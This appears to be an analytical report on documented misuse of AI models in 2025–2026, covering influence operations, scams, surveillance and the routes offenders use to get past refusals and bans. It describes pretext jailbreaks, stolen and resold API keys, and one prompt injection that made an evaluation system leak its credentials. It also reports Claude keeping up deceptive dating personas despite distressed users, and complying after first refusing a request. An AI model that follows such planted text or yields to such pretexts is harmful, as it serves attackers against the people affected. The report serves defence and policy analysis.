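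AI also greatly helped people working alone. In the spring of 2026 a French-speaking activist, GTG-50029, used Claude with stolen access keys to attack European political parties, media organisations and think-tanks. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and built a dark web site where visitors could search by name for people affiliated with a political movement. The site combined the stolen files with tens of millions of rows of older leaked data, including national health identifiers. Anthropic calls this one of the clearest cases it has seen of AI-assisted programming used for a mass attack on privacy.

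### Influence operations

Anthropic and OpenAI both rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far the content spreads. In Category One, the content stays within one community on one platform. In Category Two, it appears on several platforms but doesn't spread beyond the operation's own accounts, and in Category Three, it shows some sign of reaching a real audience. The higher categories require wider exposure, for example through broadcasters. Anthropic rated eight of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report, and placed only one above Category Three.

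A French digital advertising agency ran GTG-54002, a network of about 70 fake news sites that posed as independent local newsrooms. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and adapted others from real journalists' work, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different countries. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented reporters. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the articles. The topics suggested a customer interested in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda, but Anthropic could not confirm who was paying.

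Very few real people seem to have responded. Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little observable engagement, and Anthropic rated the network Category Two. Anthropic says it stopped the operation before an audience could form. This is possible, but the network was already publishing coordinated articles in September 2025 and Anthropic's report covers disruptions from December onwards, so the network had at least a couple of months to find readers.

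GTG-04001 produced much less but reached many more people. A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to prepare daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a local FM station. According to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, the Russian mercenary company Wagner created and funded the station in 2017. The operator supplied pro-Russian and anti-French talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts and posts that appeared to come from local journalists. Telegram channels and other local news outlets then picked up the content. Anthropic rated the operation Category Four.

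Claude also helped to manage the station. It drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and wrote criteria for scoring the staff. The operator scored articles against these criteria and asked Claude whom to keep and whom to dismiss. When Claude pointed out that the scoring was political, the operator relabelled the criteria in neutral terms and carried on. The operator also wanted Claude to name real people as militants, to provoke the security forces into acting against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

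The fake news network had plenty of articles but no audience, while the radio operation could use an existing station. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) contains a closer comparison, from a Russian content farm connected to a network called Rybar. Some AI-generated posts got tens of thousands of views, while others written by the same model in or near the same session got almost none, so the quality of the writing can't explain much of the difference. OpenAI thinks the popularity of the accounts that posted them mattered more.

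OpenAI's later reports show the same pattern. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two campaigns that likely came from China. One blamed data centres for higher electricity bills, and the other attacked American tariffs and technology policy. Neither got much engagement, but OpenAI considers them significant for what they reveal about the operators' intentions. OpenAI has a direct interest in this debate because it needs data centres, and because accounts connected with the tariff campaign had spread false claims about its products.

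In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described the International Burke Institute, a supposed think-tank in Israel with an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts that advertised the site. The posts got few views, although the associated Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

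The most successful operation of this group used AI for an even more mundane task. Its operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from 8 October 2026, covers the operation, a Russian campaign in Latin America that OpenAI named "Dark Clark" and rated Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the campaign set up a fake research centre and recruited local people who apparently had no idea they were working for Russians. Much of what the centre published seems to have been these recruits' own research.

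The operators also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, so AI contributed to the deception itself. An Iranian operation in the same report placed almost 100 articles in publications under fake bylines. But these operations, too, reached their audience through editors and institutions that people already read or trusted.

| Operation | Reported by | What AI mainly did | How the content reached people | Category |
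|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-government posts in Kenya | Anthropic | Polished posts in batches of 50 | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | One |
| Election platform in Malaysia | Anthropic | Built software to target voters and run fake accounts | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site | Two |
| Network of fake news sites | Anthropic | Wrote and rewrote articles | Its own sites and fake accounts | Two |
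| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Anthropic | Wrote at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Videos on several social media platforms | Three |
| International Burke Institute | OpenAI | Wrote promotional posts | Social media and Telegram channels | Low Three |
| Radio in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | Wrote scripts and posts, helped manage staff | An established FM station | Four |
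| Dark Clark | OpenAI | Wrote internal reports | A research centre with real employees | Five |

Audience size is the wrong measure of harm for some of these operations. Anthropic rated GTG-84006 only Category Two on the Breakout Scale. It links the operation to the People's Mojahedin Organisation of Iran, an exiled opposition movement. The operators had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate his style and hold live conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operation used almost 52,000 messages to compile psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. Reaching a few dozen people adds little to an operation's rating on the scale, but somebody could be imprisoned if a profile leaked.

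OpenAI's largest case from February 2026 also involved harassment of individuals. A user connected with Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT edit status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations" against critics of the government. According to those reports, the effort involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The tactics included forged documents and false complaints meant to get dissidents' social media accounts closed. ChatGPT refused to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but a later status report suggested that the operators had gone ahead without its help.

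### Fraud

In these records, AI works better for fraud than for propaganda, perhaps because a fraudster can profit from a few victims. The largest case in Anthropic's September 2026 collection is GTG-15001, the dating-app operation from the start of this report. A Chinese app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and then to pose as their users. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages. Writing that many messages, an average of up to 94 per person, would otherwise have required a large staff.

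The studio also hired about one real person for every three AI personas. These workers convinced doubtful users that the matches were human by making video calls and following users on social media, which Claude could not do. A smaller model from another company suggested replies for the workers to send. Users paid in-app coins for messages and matches.

No single exchange revealed the deception, because the studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for ordinary role-play or companion apps, which are legal and common. The harm came from advertising the service as fully human, and Claude could not see the advertising. In a small number of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, however, users mentioned serious illness or acute distress, and Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but kept playing the part. Better refusals might have helped in those conversations, but probably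 not in most of the others.

OpenAI divides scams into three stages, which it calls the ping, the zing and the sting. The scammer first makes contact, then creates a strong emotion such as love, greed or fear, and finally extracts money. OpenAI's February 2026 report follows two operations, both very likely from Cambodia, through these stages.

The "Date Bait" scam targeted Indonesian men. Social media advertisements for an exclusive dating service led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot sent the men to Telegram, where human scammers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages. A "mentor" then pressed each victim to complete tasks that required larger and larger payments. The scammers blocked each victim once they thought they could get no more money from him.

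The Date Bait scammers often used ChatGPT for routine office work. It analysed their accounts, translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and produced daily reports listing each victim and the final payment the scammers hoped to get. OpenAI estimates that the operation was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers' messages suggest they took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

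The second operation, "False Witness", targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers posed as lawyers from at least six fake firms, or as the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, and offered to recover the losses for a fee. They used OpenAI's models to make fake registration records and membership cards for lawyers, but most often they asked for translations, or for replies in American English or in the style of a lawyer. Public warnings about the scam from the FBI and at least one of the impersonated law firms provide some outside confirmation. The FBI said the scam targeted vulnerable people, particularly the elderly.

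TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI took further action against Cambodian scams in August 2026, banning accounts connected with the border town of Poipet. The account owners were running romance fraud, fake investments and scams in which they posed as police.

AI also helps potential victims. In 2025 OpenAI said that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. This doesn't mean that ChatGPT prevents more fraud than it causes. One scammer's message may go to hundreds of people, while someone who asks about a suspicious text may not have been about to fall for it. OpenAI can also count only the scammers it recognises, and a request to translate a friendly message into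 Indonesian shows little sign of fraud.

### Surveillance and conventional weapons

Unlike most of the other categories, surveillance allows a single customer to affect a whole country. A consultant in Mali, probably working alone, used Claude to build the state intelligence service a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part of the system that writes a report on whoever uses a given phone number. Anthropic banned the account, but the ban could not shut down the finished system because it runs on local computers with a different model.

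In Iran, two units that Anthropic links to the security agencies used 16 accounts between them. One claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. The other used Claude to build, among other things, a browser extension disguised as a prayer-times tool that collected people's identities from social networks. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but accepted many of the requests to write surveillance software. Chinese security bodies and their contractors mostly used Claude for analysis. In one case, Claude refused to write a report on suppressing unrest, then complied when the user asked again. The report named ten private citizens whom the authorities should "control".

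Conventional weapons are a new category for Anthropic, with six cases in the September 2026 report. Three came from China, two from Russia and one from Yemen. The Yemeni group was developing a guided rocket and longer-range missiles. It used several copies of Claude as an engineering team, with one writing guidance software and another reviewing it. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the group hid the purpose of the work and spread it over many sessions. The group's test of a guided rocket seems to have failed, because within hours its engineers asked Claude what had gone wrong.

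In one of the Russian cases, freelance developers wanted to build a swarm of attack drones. Their design allowed an onboard model to choose targets, including people, and order a detonation without human approval. They tested the swarm in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic doesn't report that either group put a working weapon into service. Both groups already had engineering skills and hardware, and Claude mainly supplied software they would otherwise have had to write themselves.

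### From faster methods to autonomous operations

In October 2025, OpenAI concluded that offenders were using AI to speed up established methods and that its models had not given them new offensive capabilities. Less than a year later, Anthropic described operations in which AI agents spent hours or days breaking into networks and stealing data with little supervision.

The attackers' methods changed less than this contrast suggests. According to Anthropic, none of the cyber operations in its report depended on an entirely novel technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched software and phishing, as earlier attackers did. But they needed far fewer people, which can change who is worth attacking. Suppose one attack in fifty succeeds and brings in $10,000. Each attempt is then worth $200 on average, so a criminal who has to pay a specialist for a week will leave such targets alone.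 If an AI agent can make the same attempt for $20, these targets become profitable.

GTG-10007's search for unknown flaws is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's conclusion. A small group that includes undergraduates would not normally find such flaws in several security products and devices at once. Specialists have long used similar methods to look for them, so one could still call this an old method made faster, but a large enough increase in speed gives people an ability they didn't have before.

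The two companies' findings probably differ partly because their products and choice of cases differ. Four-fifths of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied had misused Claude Code, which can run commands as well as write text. Their sample shows that highly autonomous attacks were not typical, at least up to March 2026. Anthropic chose its later cases for their novelty, so they are better evidence of what attackers can now do than of what most attackers do.

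The offenders used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos. The stronger safeguards on those models may have kept attackers away, or the older models may have been good enough.

OpenAI's judgement of 2025 has held up fairly well outside cyberattacks. The dating apps and the Bangladeshi fake news operation ran largely on their own, but propaganda still depended on finding an audience. Many of the fraudsters mostly wanted translation and help with office work. Greater autonomy doesn't necessarily mean greater harm in cyberattacks either. A person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins Anthropic reports.

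## How do people who are refused or banned still get AI help?

A refusal denies one request, and the user can reword it or take it to another model. A ban closes an account, so the user has to find another way to access the model, which will still have the same trained refusals. Someone who wants help that the model doesn't readily give has to get around both.

People in the documented cases lied about their purpose, asked only for things that looked innocent, stole other customers' access, bought access from resellers, moved to a more permissive model, or ran an open-weight one. Some also used jailbreaks of the kind academics study. Many combined several methods, and the evidence is much better for some methods than for others.

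### False purposes and ordinary requests

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described an attacker linked to China who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the attacker had already broken into. Gemini declined to give details. The attacker then claimed to be playing in a capture-the-flag contest, a legal competition for practising hacking, and Gemini supplied information that could help exploit the system. The attacker opened many later requests with the same excuse. Muddy Water, an Iranian state-sponsored group, similarly posed as a student working on a final university project or as someone writing a paper on cybersecurity.

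Giving a model a false purpose for a request is a jailbreak in the broad sense. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group used the term "persona-driven jailbreaking" for a version in which the user casts the model as a security expert, and called it simple. But the user states the request openly and lies only about the context. Google acknowledges that the questions an attacker asks while posing as a contestant would be harmless from a real one. A model that refused everyone who mentioned a contest would block students and professional security testers as well as the attacker.

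Sometimes the request itself gives reason to doubt the user's stated purpose. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February 2026 that APT31, a Chinese group, claimed to be a security researcher trying out a new tool but asked about specific targets in the United States. A model could reasonably require proof of permission before helping with such a request.

There is strong evidence that attackers lie about why they want help. Google's investigators have the requests, and three consecutive reports of theirs describe different groups doing this. They don't report how often the lie fails, but it sometimes does. UNC795, another Chinese group, used Gemini several days a week, and Gemini did not comply when the group tried to create tools that Google's policy forbids. The group still used Gemini for research and to fix code.

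Muddy Water's case also shows a drawback of refusing too early. The group gave Gemini a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key, and this helped Google disrupt the wider campaign. An attacker who gave up after the first refusal would have revealed less.

Other requests need no excuse because they look harmless on their own. HONESTCUE, malware that Google first saw in September 2025, sends Gemini a fixed request for a short piece of code, then runs the code it gets back. Google Threat Intelligence Group says the request is not malicious in itself and is unlikely to look malicious without the malware around it. Gemini received only the request, whereas Google's investigators also had samples of the malware. The investigators suspect that one person or a small group wrote HONESTCUE and was still testing it, so the case shows that this method is possible,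 not that it has hurt anyone.

A method between these two is to tone down a request after it is refused. The company behind the election platform in Malaysia had Claude help with dossiers of invented allegations. Claude identified one of them as material for political defamation and refused. According to Anthropic, the user then negotiated milder wording and kept building towards the same capability.

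Making innocent-looking requests is probably the most common way around a refusal or ban, and it is the hardest to count. In its May report, Google Threat Intelligence Group found that attackers mostly use language models as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting. A company can classify such a request as misuse only after it has identified the user as an offender in some other way, so its records of this misuse leave out everyone it hasn't identified.

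### Stolen keys

Software that uses a commercial model sends the provider an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer to bill. Anthropic points out that anyone who copies the key can resell it, use the model at the customer's expense, and have the provider attribute that use to the customer. This misattribution weakens account bans in particular, because closing the account also cuts off the victim.

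GTG-50029, the lone activist who attacked European political parties, ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys. The activist wrote a program to find keys that developers had left in public software, and spread the work across them so that it blended in with the owners' traffic. The activist therefore needed neither a paid account nor a false identity. The model was still trained to refuse harmful requests, but Anthropic's description of the campaign doesn't mention any refusals.

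People can also steal AI access in the course of another crime. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took AI keys from several companies they had broken into and used one victim's key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations.

AI access became the main target of GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously broken into hotel booking and financial technology platforms. In one case, the criminal took about 26 gigabytes of data and hoped to make between $1.5 million and $2.5 million from it. The criminal later planted instructions in a system that an AI vendor used for automated evaluations. The system followed them and revealed its credentials, including the vendor's keys for several AI providers. GTG-50020 switched to those keys and used them to continue attacking the vendor and others.

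In a follow-on campaign, GTG-50020 used similar techniques against roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Its stated goal was to gain access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen ways to do this, and all of them failed.

The first theft was a prompt injection, a type of attack that academics study, so robustness research is relevant to stolen keys in this case. But the relevant defence is to stop an AI system from obeying text planted by a stranger. Training Claude to refuse more harmful requests would not have protected the vendor's keys.

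Google's findings support Anthropic's. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a thriving black market in stolen keys, which thieves often collect from badly secured open-source tools. In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for compromising LiteLLM, a widely used program that connects other software to several AI providers. Google warned that the compromise could expose many more keys. Microsoft's lawsuit against the network it calls Storm-2139 also concerns stolen access to AI services.

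Anthropic and Google both have an interest in blaming customers, and Anthropic stresses that nobody broke into its own systems. But the two companies investigated different groups and describe much the same trade, so the evidence for this route is among the best for any of them.

### Resellers and pooled accounts

Some stolen keys end up with resellers, who offer access to well-known models at a discount. One of these resellers, GTG-50021, was a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers that advertised cheap access to Claude. According to Anthropic, the group secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, while its software stole their Anthropic login details. It then sold these details to other resellers.

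Most people who use unofficial resellers may have no criminal purpose. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) attributes the demand to AI companies' regional blocks, their bans on reselling access, and prices that suit businesses better than students. Researchers in countries such as China still want to use the leading models in their work, so a market has grown to serve them. The market also helps offenders, because their requests arrive mixed with those of people who use resellers only because of where they live.

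A reseller typically runs a relay, a service that receives the customer's request and passes it to a provider. The provider sees the relay's account but not the customer. The relay can read and change everything that passes between them.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They put the same questions to each relay and to the official service, and compared how often the answers were right. Seven of the ten cheap relays behaved differently from the official model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few relays, the difference between the price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The test also can't show whether a relay swapped the model or changed the instructions or settings.

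The relays were unreliable in other ways too. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. Four returned instructions for using outside tools after the researchers had switched tools off, though none of the relays did this in a second round 11 to 18 days later.

Wu and colleagues did not choose their relays at random, and they left out those that accept only cryptocurrency or have no English interface. Criminals might well prefer those relays. The study is therefore good independent evidence that the market exists and that buyers often don't get what was advertised, but it can't show how many of the customers are offenders.

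In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that UNC5673, a Chinese group that targets governments in South and Southeast Asia, used relay software to pool accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Another group, UNC6201, tried to use a public tool that opens premium accounts automatically. If a provider bans one account in such a pool, the others can take over its traffic. Each account also holds only part of an offender's requests, so stateful monitoring has less to analyse. The relay platform that served biologists in blocked countries was a more specialised version of the same system.

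Offenders can do much of this without special software. The person who ran the fake news operation for rural Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Iranian propaganda workers, whose country Anthropic blocks, got past the region check by registering with foreign phone numbers and hiding their location behind VPNs, which route a connection through another country. Anthropic identified them partly because they kept naming their institutions and jobs in conversation with Claude.

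### More permissive models and open-weight models

A user can also take a refused request to another company. There is less evidence of this, because neither company can see both the refusal and what happened next. The biology platform and the surveillance system in Mali are exceptions, since Anthropic found that each could run on another model.

Running a large open-weight model takes expensive hardware, so some offenders use a hosting service. The clearest documented case involves APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government. In June 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group found that APT28 was using malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. The malware was disguised as an image generator. In the background, it used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight Chinese model, through a hosting service to generate commands that would collect documents and details of the victim's computer.

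PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware Google had seen query a language model in a live operation. Ukraine's computer emergency team also reported on it. The malware reached Qwen through Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, probably with stolen credentials. Hugging Face could therefore have cut off the access, though the model's developer could not. A criminal who runs an open-weight model on rented computers still depends on a company that can intervene.

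### What cybercrime forums reveal about jailbreaks

Company reports contain few jailbreaks as elaborate as those in academic papers. Offenders may seldom use them, or companies may miss the ones that work. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) examined the question through what people on cybercrime forums tell each other.

Their data came from CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts that the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre has gathered from underground forums and chat channels. A keyword search for AI terms, limited to threads that began after November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, left 97,895 threads up to December 2025. The researchers then selected 3,203 of these to read and code by hand:

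- 300 threads drawn at random across forums and dates;
- 300 drawn at random from each of the topics that a statistical model had found in the data;
- 2,603 that a small open-weight language model had picked out as discussions of coding with AI.

The third group makes up four-fifths of the sample, and it misled the researchers when they looked at it alone. They had asked the language model for long, detailed discussions of AI coding, so it found those and missed far more common uses of AI. About one in five of the discussions it chose were off-topic. The random samples corrected this bias, and one researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions. The team read another 575 threads for an update to July 2026.

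Many of the early threads were about "dark AI", chatbots such as WormGPT that sellers advertised as free of restrictions and often as specially trained for crime. Forum members begged for free access and speculated at length about what such tools might do. But Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that anyone had used them successfully to learn to hack or to produce working tools. Users complained that the code was useless unless an expert guided and corrected the model.

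The makers of one much-publicised product eventually withdrew it and played it down. They wrote that it was in effect an unrestricted ChatGPT, that it ran on GPT-J 6B, an open model anyone could use, and that a well-known jailbreak of the real ChatGPT would do as well or better. They blamed the press for making it sound dangerous.

Google Threat Intelligence Group found a similar gap between advertising and product in Xanthorox, which combined open-source software with several commercial models, including a jailbroken Gemini. Its sellers had presented it as a custom, self-hosted AI for writing malware and phishing messages. Google then shut down the accounts and projects it had linked to the service. Google can disrupt a product that secretly depends on Gemini by closing its accounts or training Gemini to refuse its requests, but it could not do this to an independent criminal model.

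This also helps explain why the sources seem to conflict. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that the underground market for AI tools had matured and offered several products for phishing, malware and research on software flaws. Hughes and colleagues found no serious malware or tools for sale that included a language model. Google was mostly describing what sellers advertised, while Hughes and colleagues, who studied forums, looked for signs that the products worked. Advertisements are weak evidence that a product works, especially when buyers can't report fraud to the police.

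From 2024 onwards, forum members talked less about dark AI and more about jailbreaking mainstream models. They had some success at first, but after late 2024 they complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Many said that the Chinese company DeepSeek restricted its models less than American companies did. Others turned to offline open models. These were slower and much less useful, but a known jailbreak keeps working on them because nobody updates them. In the first half of 2026, people were still looking for jailbreaks and describing increasingly elaborate methods.

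### Why short-lived jailbreaks matter

Forum members who can't invent a jailbreak have to rely on one that somebody else has shared, so how long it keeps working matters as much to them as its success rate. Suppose two jailbreaks have the same success rate on the day they are tested, and each takes five hours to find. The one that lasts a year requires about six minutes of searching per week of use, while the one that lasts a week requires five hours, and its user has to start searching again just when the first project is making progress.

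Hughes and colleagues conclude that refusals and filters add enough friction to keep unskilled users from building anything large on these models, even though a determined person can get around them. This finding is more persuasive because their paper is otherwise sharply critical of the AI industry. It is also compatible with the UK AI Security Institute breaking every system it tested, because the institute's specialists can find a new jailbreak when a company fixes the old one, and most forum members can't.

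They also suggest measuring this friction by tracking what people charge to get around it. In 2023, one forum seller asked $1 for each fake nude image of a real person. Such a service can find customers only while most of them can't easily make the images themselves. In early 2026, the image generator in X's chatbot Grok let untrained users make sexualised images of real people without a middleman, and the abuse became widespread enough to prompt calls for a ban on the platform.

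However, the evidence doesn't show how much refusals hold beginners back, because beginners on these forums have hardly ever had a strong model with no restrictions. The strong models all had restrictions, and at least one of the unrestricted products ran on a weak model. If unrestricted dark AI did little for beginners, the weak model may be the reason. Or lack of skill may have held them back more than refusals did, in which case removing every refusal from ChatGPT would have changed little. As open-weight models improve, beginners will get strong models with no restrictions, and the value of refusals will then depend on how far ahead the best restricted models stay.

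The researchers also did not measure how long jailbreaks lasted. The figure of a few days to a week comes from users' comments, and people are more likely to complain about a method that has stopped working than to advertise one that still works. A forum member with a reliable jailbreak has good reason to keep quiet about it, because publicity gets it fixed. The decline is probably real, because users would otherwise have had little reason to move to worse models, but its size is uncertain.

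### Do attackers still need skill?

The forum study found that coding with Claude became normal on the forums from January 2026, but still mainly benefited people who could already program. Beginners complained that they couldn't get anything useful from it, and people with some skill announced finished projects but then couldn't make money from them. This is nearly the opposite of Anthropic's statement in September 2026 that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The study also found more sellers offering fake access to Claude, which fits Anthropic's account of GTG-50021.

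The sources disagree partly because they looked at different people. Hughes and colleagues read forums that anyone can join and did not see private groups, state agencies or organised gangs. Anthropic selected the most notable cases among its own users. A forum full of disappointed beginners can easily coexist with a few highly capable attackers.

Research based on forums can miss serious misuse. The researchers found no credible account of a forum member using a language model to discover a new software flaw. But in May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that prominent criminals had obtained a working attack on a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool and had planned to use it on a large scale. Google was highly confident that an AI model other than Gemini had helped find the flaw and write the attack. The code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented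 severity score, which a human criminal would have little reason to include. Google warned the tool's developer and may have prevented the attack.

Anthropic's claim also conflates AI replacing labour with AI replacing skill. The evidence that it replaces labour is strong, since GTG-50029 ran a whole campaign alone and GTG-50020 took on about thirty companies in four days. There is weaker evidence that it replaces skill. GTG-50029 also found a way to exploit a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and used Claude to develop and debug the attack. Anthropic presents this as AI turning a low-level activist into an advanced threat, but it doesn't establish how much the activist could have done before. Somebody who thinks of searching public software for keys and knows how to hide among their owners' traffic already has some skill.

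Two cases come closer to supporting the stronger claim. The ShinyHunters affiliates often had the AI make sense of systems they did not understand, and two of the operators in Changsha were undergraduates. But the affiliates were experienced thieves, and the students were studying computer engineering.

Google's later reports tend to support Anthropic's account, again more clearly on resources than on skill. In September, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) covered Google's warning that criminals and state-backed groups were using AI to automate and enlarge their attacks. In November, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reported that both kinds of attacker were increasingly adopting frameworks in which several AI agents work together. Anyone can download some of these frameworks,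 and GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 both used public ones. Most of the forum data predates this development, and even the update ends in July. If the frameworks become easy enough to use, the forum study's reassuring result about beginners could quickly become outdated.

The most plausible reading for now is that AI lets moderately skilled people do the work of a team but helps unskilled people much less. Refusals slow down unskilled people, but moderately skilled people have other ways to get AI help, and better jailbreak defences would block few of them. Several of the remaining ways depend on who holds the account, so identity and account checks are a more natural remedy for those.

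| Route | Documented example | Strength of the evidence | Would a better jailbreak defence close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False but plausible purpose | The attacker who claimed to be in a hacking contest | Strong that it happens, since Google has the requests; success rate unknown | Partly, at the risk of refusing real students and security staff |
| Requests that need no disguise | HONESTCUE | Strong that it happens; nobody can count it | No |
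| Stolen keys and accounts | GTG-50020, GTG-50029 | Strong, from two companies | No, though the model can still refuse the thief's requests |
| Resellers and pooled accounts | GTG-50021, UNC5673 | Strong that the market exists; weak on how many customers are offenders | No, though refusals still apply if the reseller delivers the real model |
| A more permissive company's model | Forum members who preferred DeepSeek | Limited, mostly users' own statements | Only if the more permissive company adopts it |
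| Open-weight models | APT28's PROMPTSTEAL | Strong for APT28; forum posts for ordinary criminals | No, because users can retrain the model or keep an old version |
| Jailbreaks proper | Xanthorox, methods shared on forums | Good that people use them; weak on how long they last | Yes for most unskilled users, but probably not for specialists |

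## What do court cases and abuse records show?

Company threat reports contain little about sexual images or violent crime, and they can't be used to total victims' fraud losses. Hotlines, courts, police and regulators know more about these harms because victims and witnesses report to them. In many of the best-documented cases, offenders used tools that had no relevant safeguards to bypass.

### Child sexual abuse images

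US law requires American companies to report to NCMEC's CyberTipline any child sexual abuse material they become aware of. In 2025 the CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports, and more than 1.5 million of them had some connection with generative AI. In 2023 there were 4,700 such reports, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI*.

Most of that increase came from Amazon AI Services, which accounted for 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). These reports concerned suspected abuse images in datasets for training AI models and contained nothing the police could act on. NCMEC sorts the other reports as follows.

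| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Users altering existing abuse material with AI tools, without text prompts | More than 145,000 |
| Some connection with generative AI, but too little information to tell what it was | More than 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse material from uploaded images and text prompts | More than 30,000 |
| Abuse material in AI training data | More than 12,000 |
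| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | More than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* lists 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, generating or trying to generate AI abuse material. In about 80% of them, people were altering existing abuse material. Fingerprint matching can often catch these people, whatever they type, but it fails when an offender starts from an ordinary photograph of a child.

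The reports don't show how often safeguards failed. Companies file them both when they block an attempt and when they notice the finished image afterwards, and someone who runs an open-weight model at home generates no report. Many reports also contain too little information to use. NCMEC lists 12 companies that, in more than half of their reports, left out the information needed to locate the offence. They include Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies (a chatbot company) and X.AI (the developer of Grok), though NCMEC says Amazon and X.AI improved considerably in early 2026.

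NCMEC has identified more than 275 victims of AI-generated abuse material. In many of these cases, the offender knew the child and had direct access to them. Offenders also use such images to extort children they have never met.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds abuse material online and works to get it removed, instead counts the individual images and videos that its analysts find and judge illegal under UK law. One prolific offender can therefore account for a large share of the total. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos for 2025. Videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, and 65% of the 2025 videos fell into the most severe legal category.

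The IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). That is 40% more than the 4,512 that Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports for all of 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender.

The rise looks a little less dramatic over a longer period. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) describes the 2025 total as a 14% increase, which implies about 7,000 for 2024, nearly all of it still images. If the IWF counted both years the same way, still images fell by more than a third in 2025 while videos multiplied. The growth in 2026 therefore starts from a low year, although at this rate 2026 will easily exceed 2024 too. AI-generated material remains a small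 part of all the abuse material the IWF deals with.

Children report some of this abuse themselves. In the first half of 2026, British children sent 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were faked, compared with 397 in the whole of 2025. According to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software. These numbers are much smaller than NCMEC's, but each report comes from a child who knows about the image and wants it removed.

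Experts and police told NBC News that offenders exploit loopholes in AI systems, use open-source models and go to ready-made platforms for sexual exploitation. Only exploiting loopholes involves defeating a safeguard. The IWF adds that it takes little skill or money to adapt an image generator to depict a particular child. Britain has responded by making it a crime to adapt or distribute AI models designed to generate abuse material. This seems sensible, because nobody can train a model to refuse if its makers want it to comply.

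### Convictions

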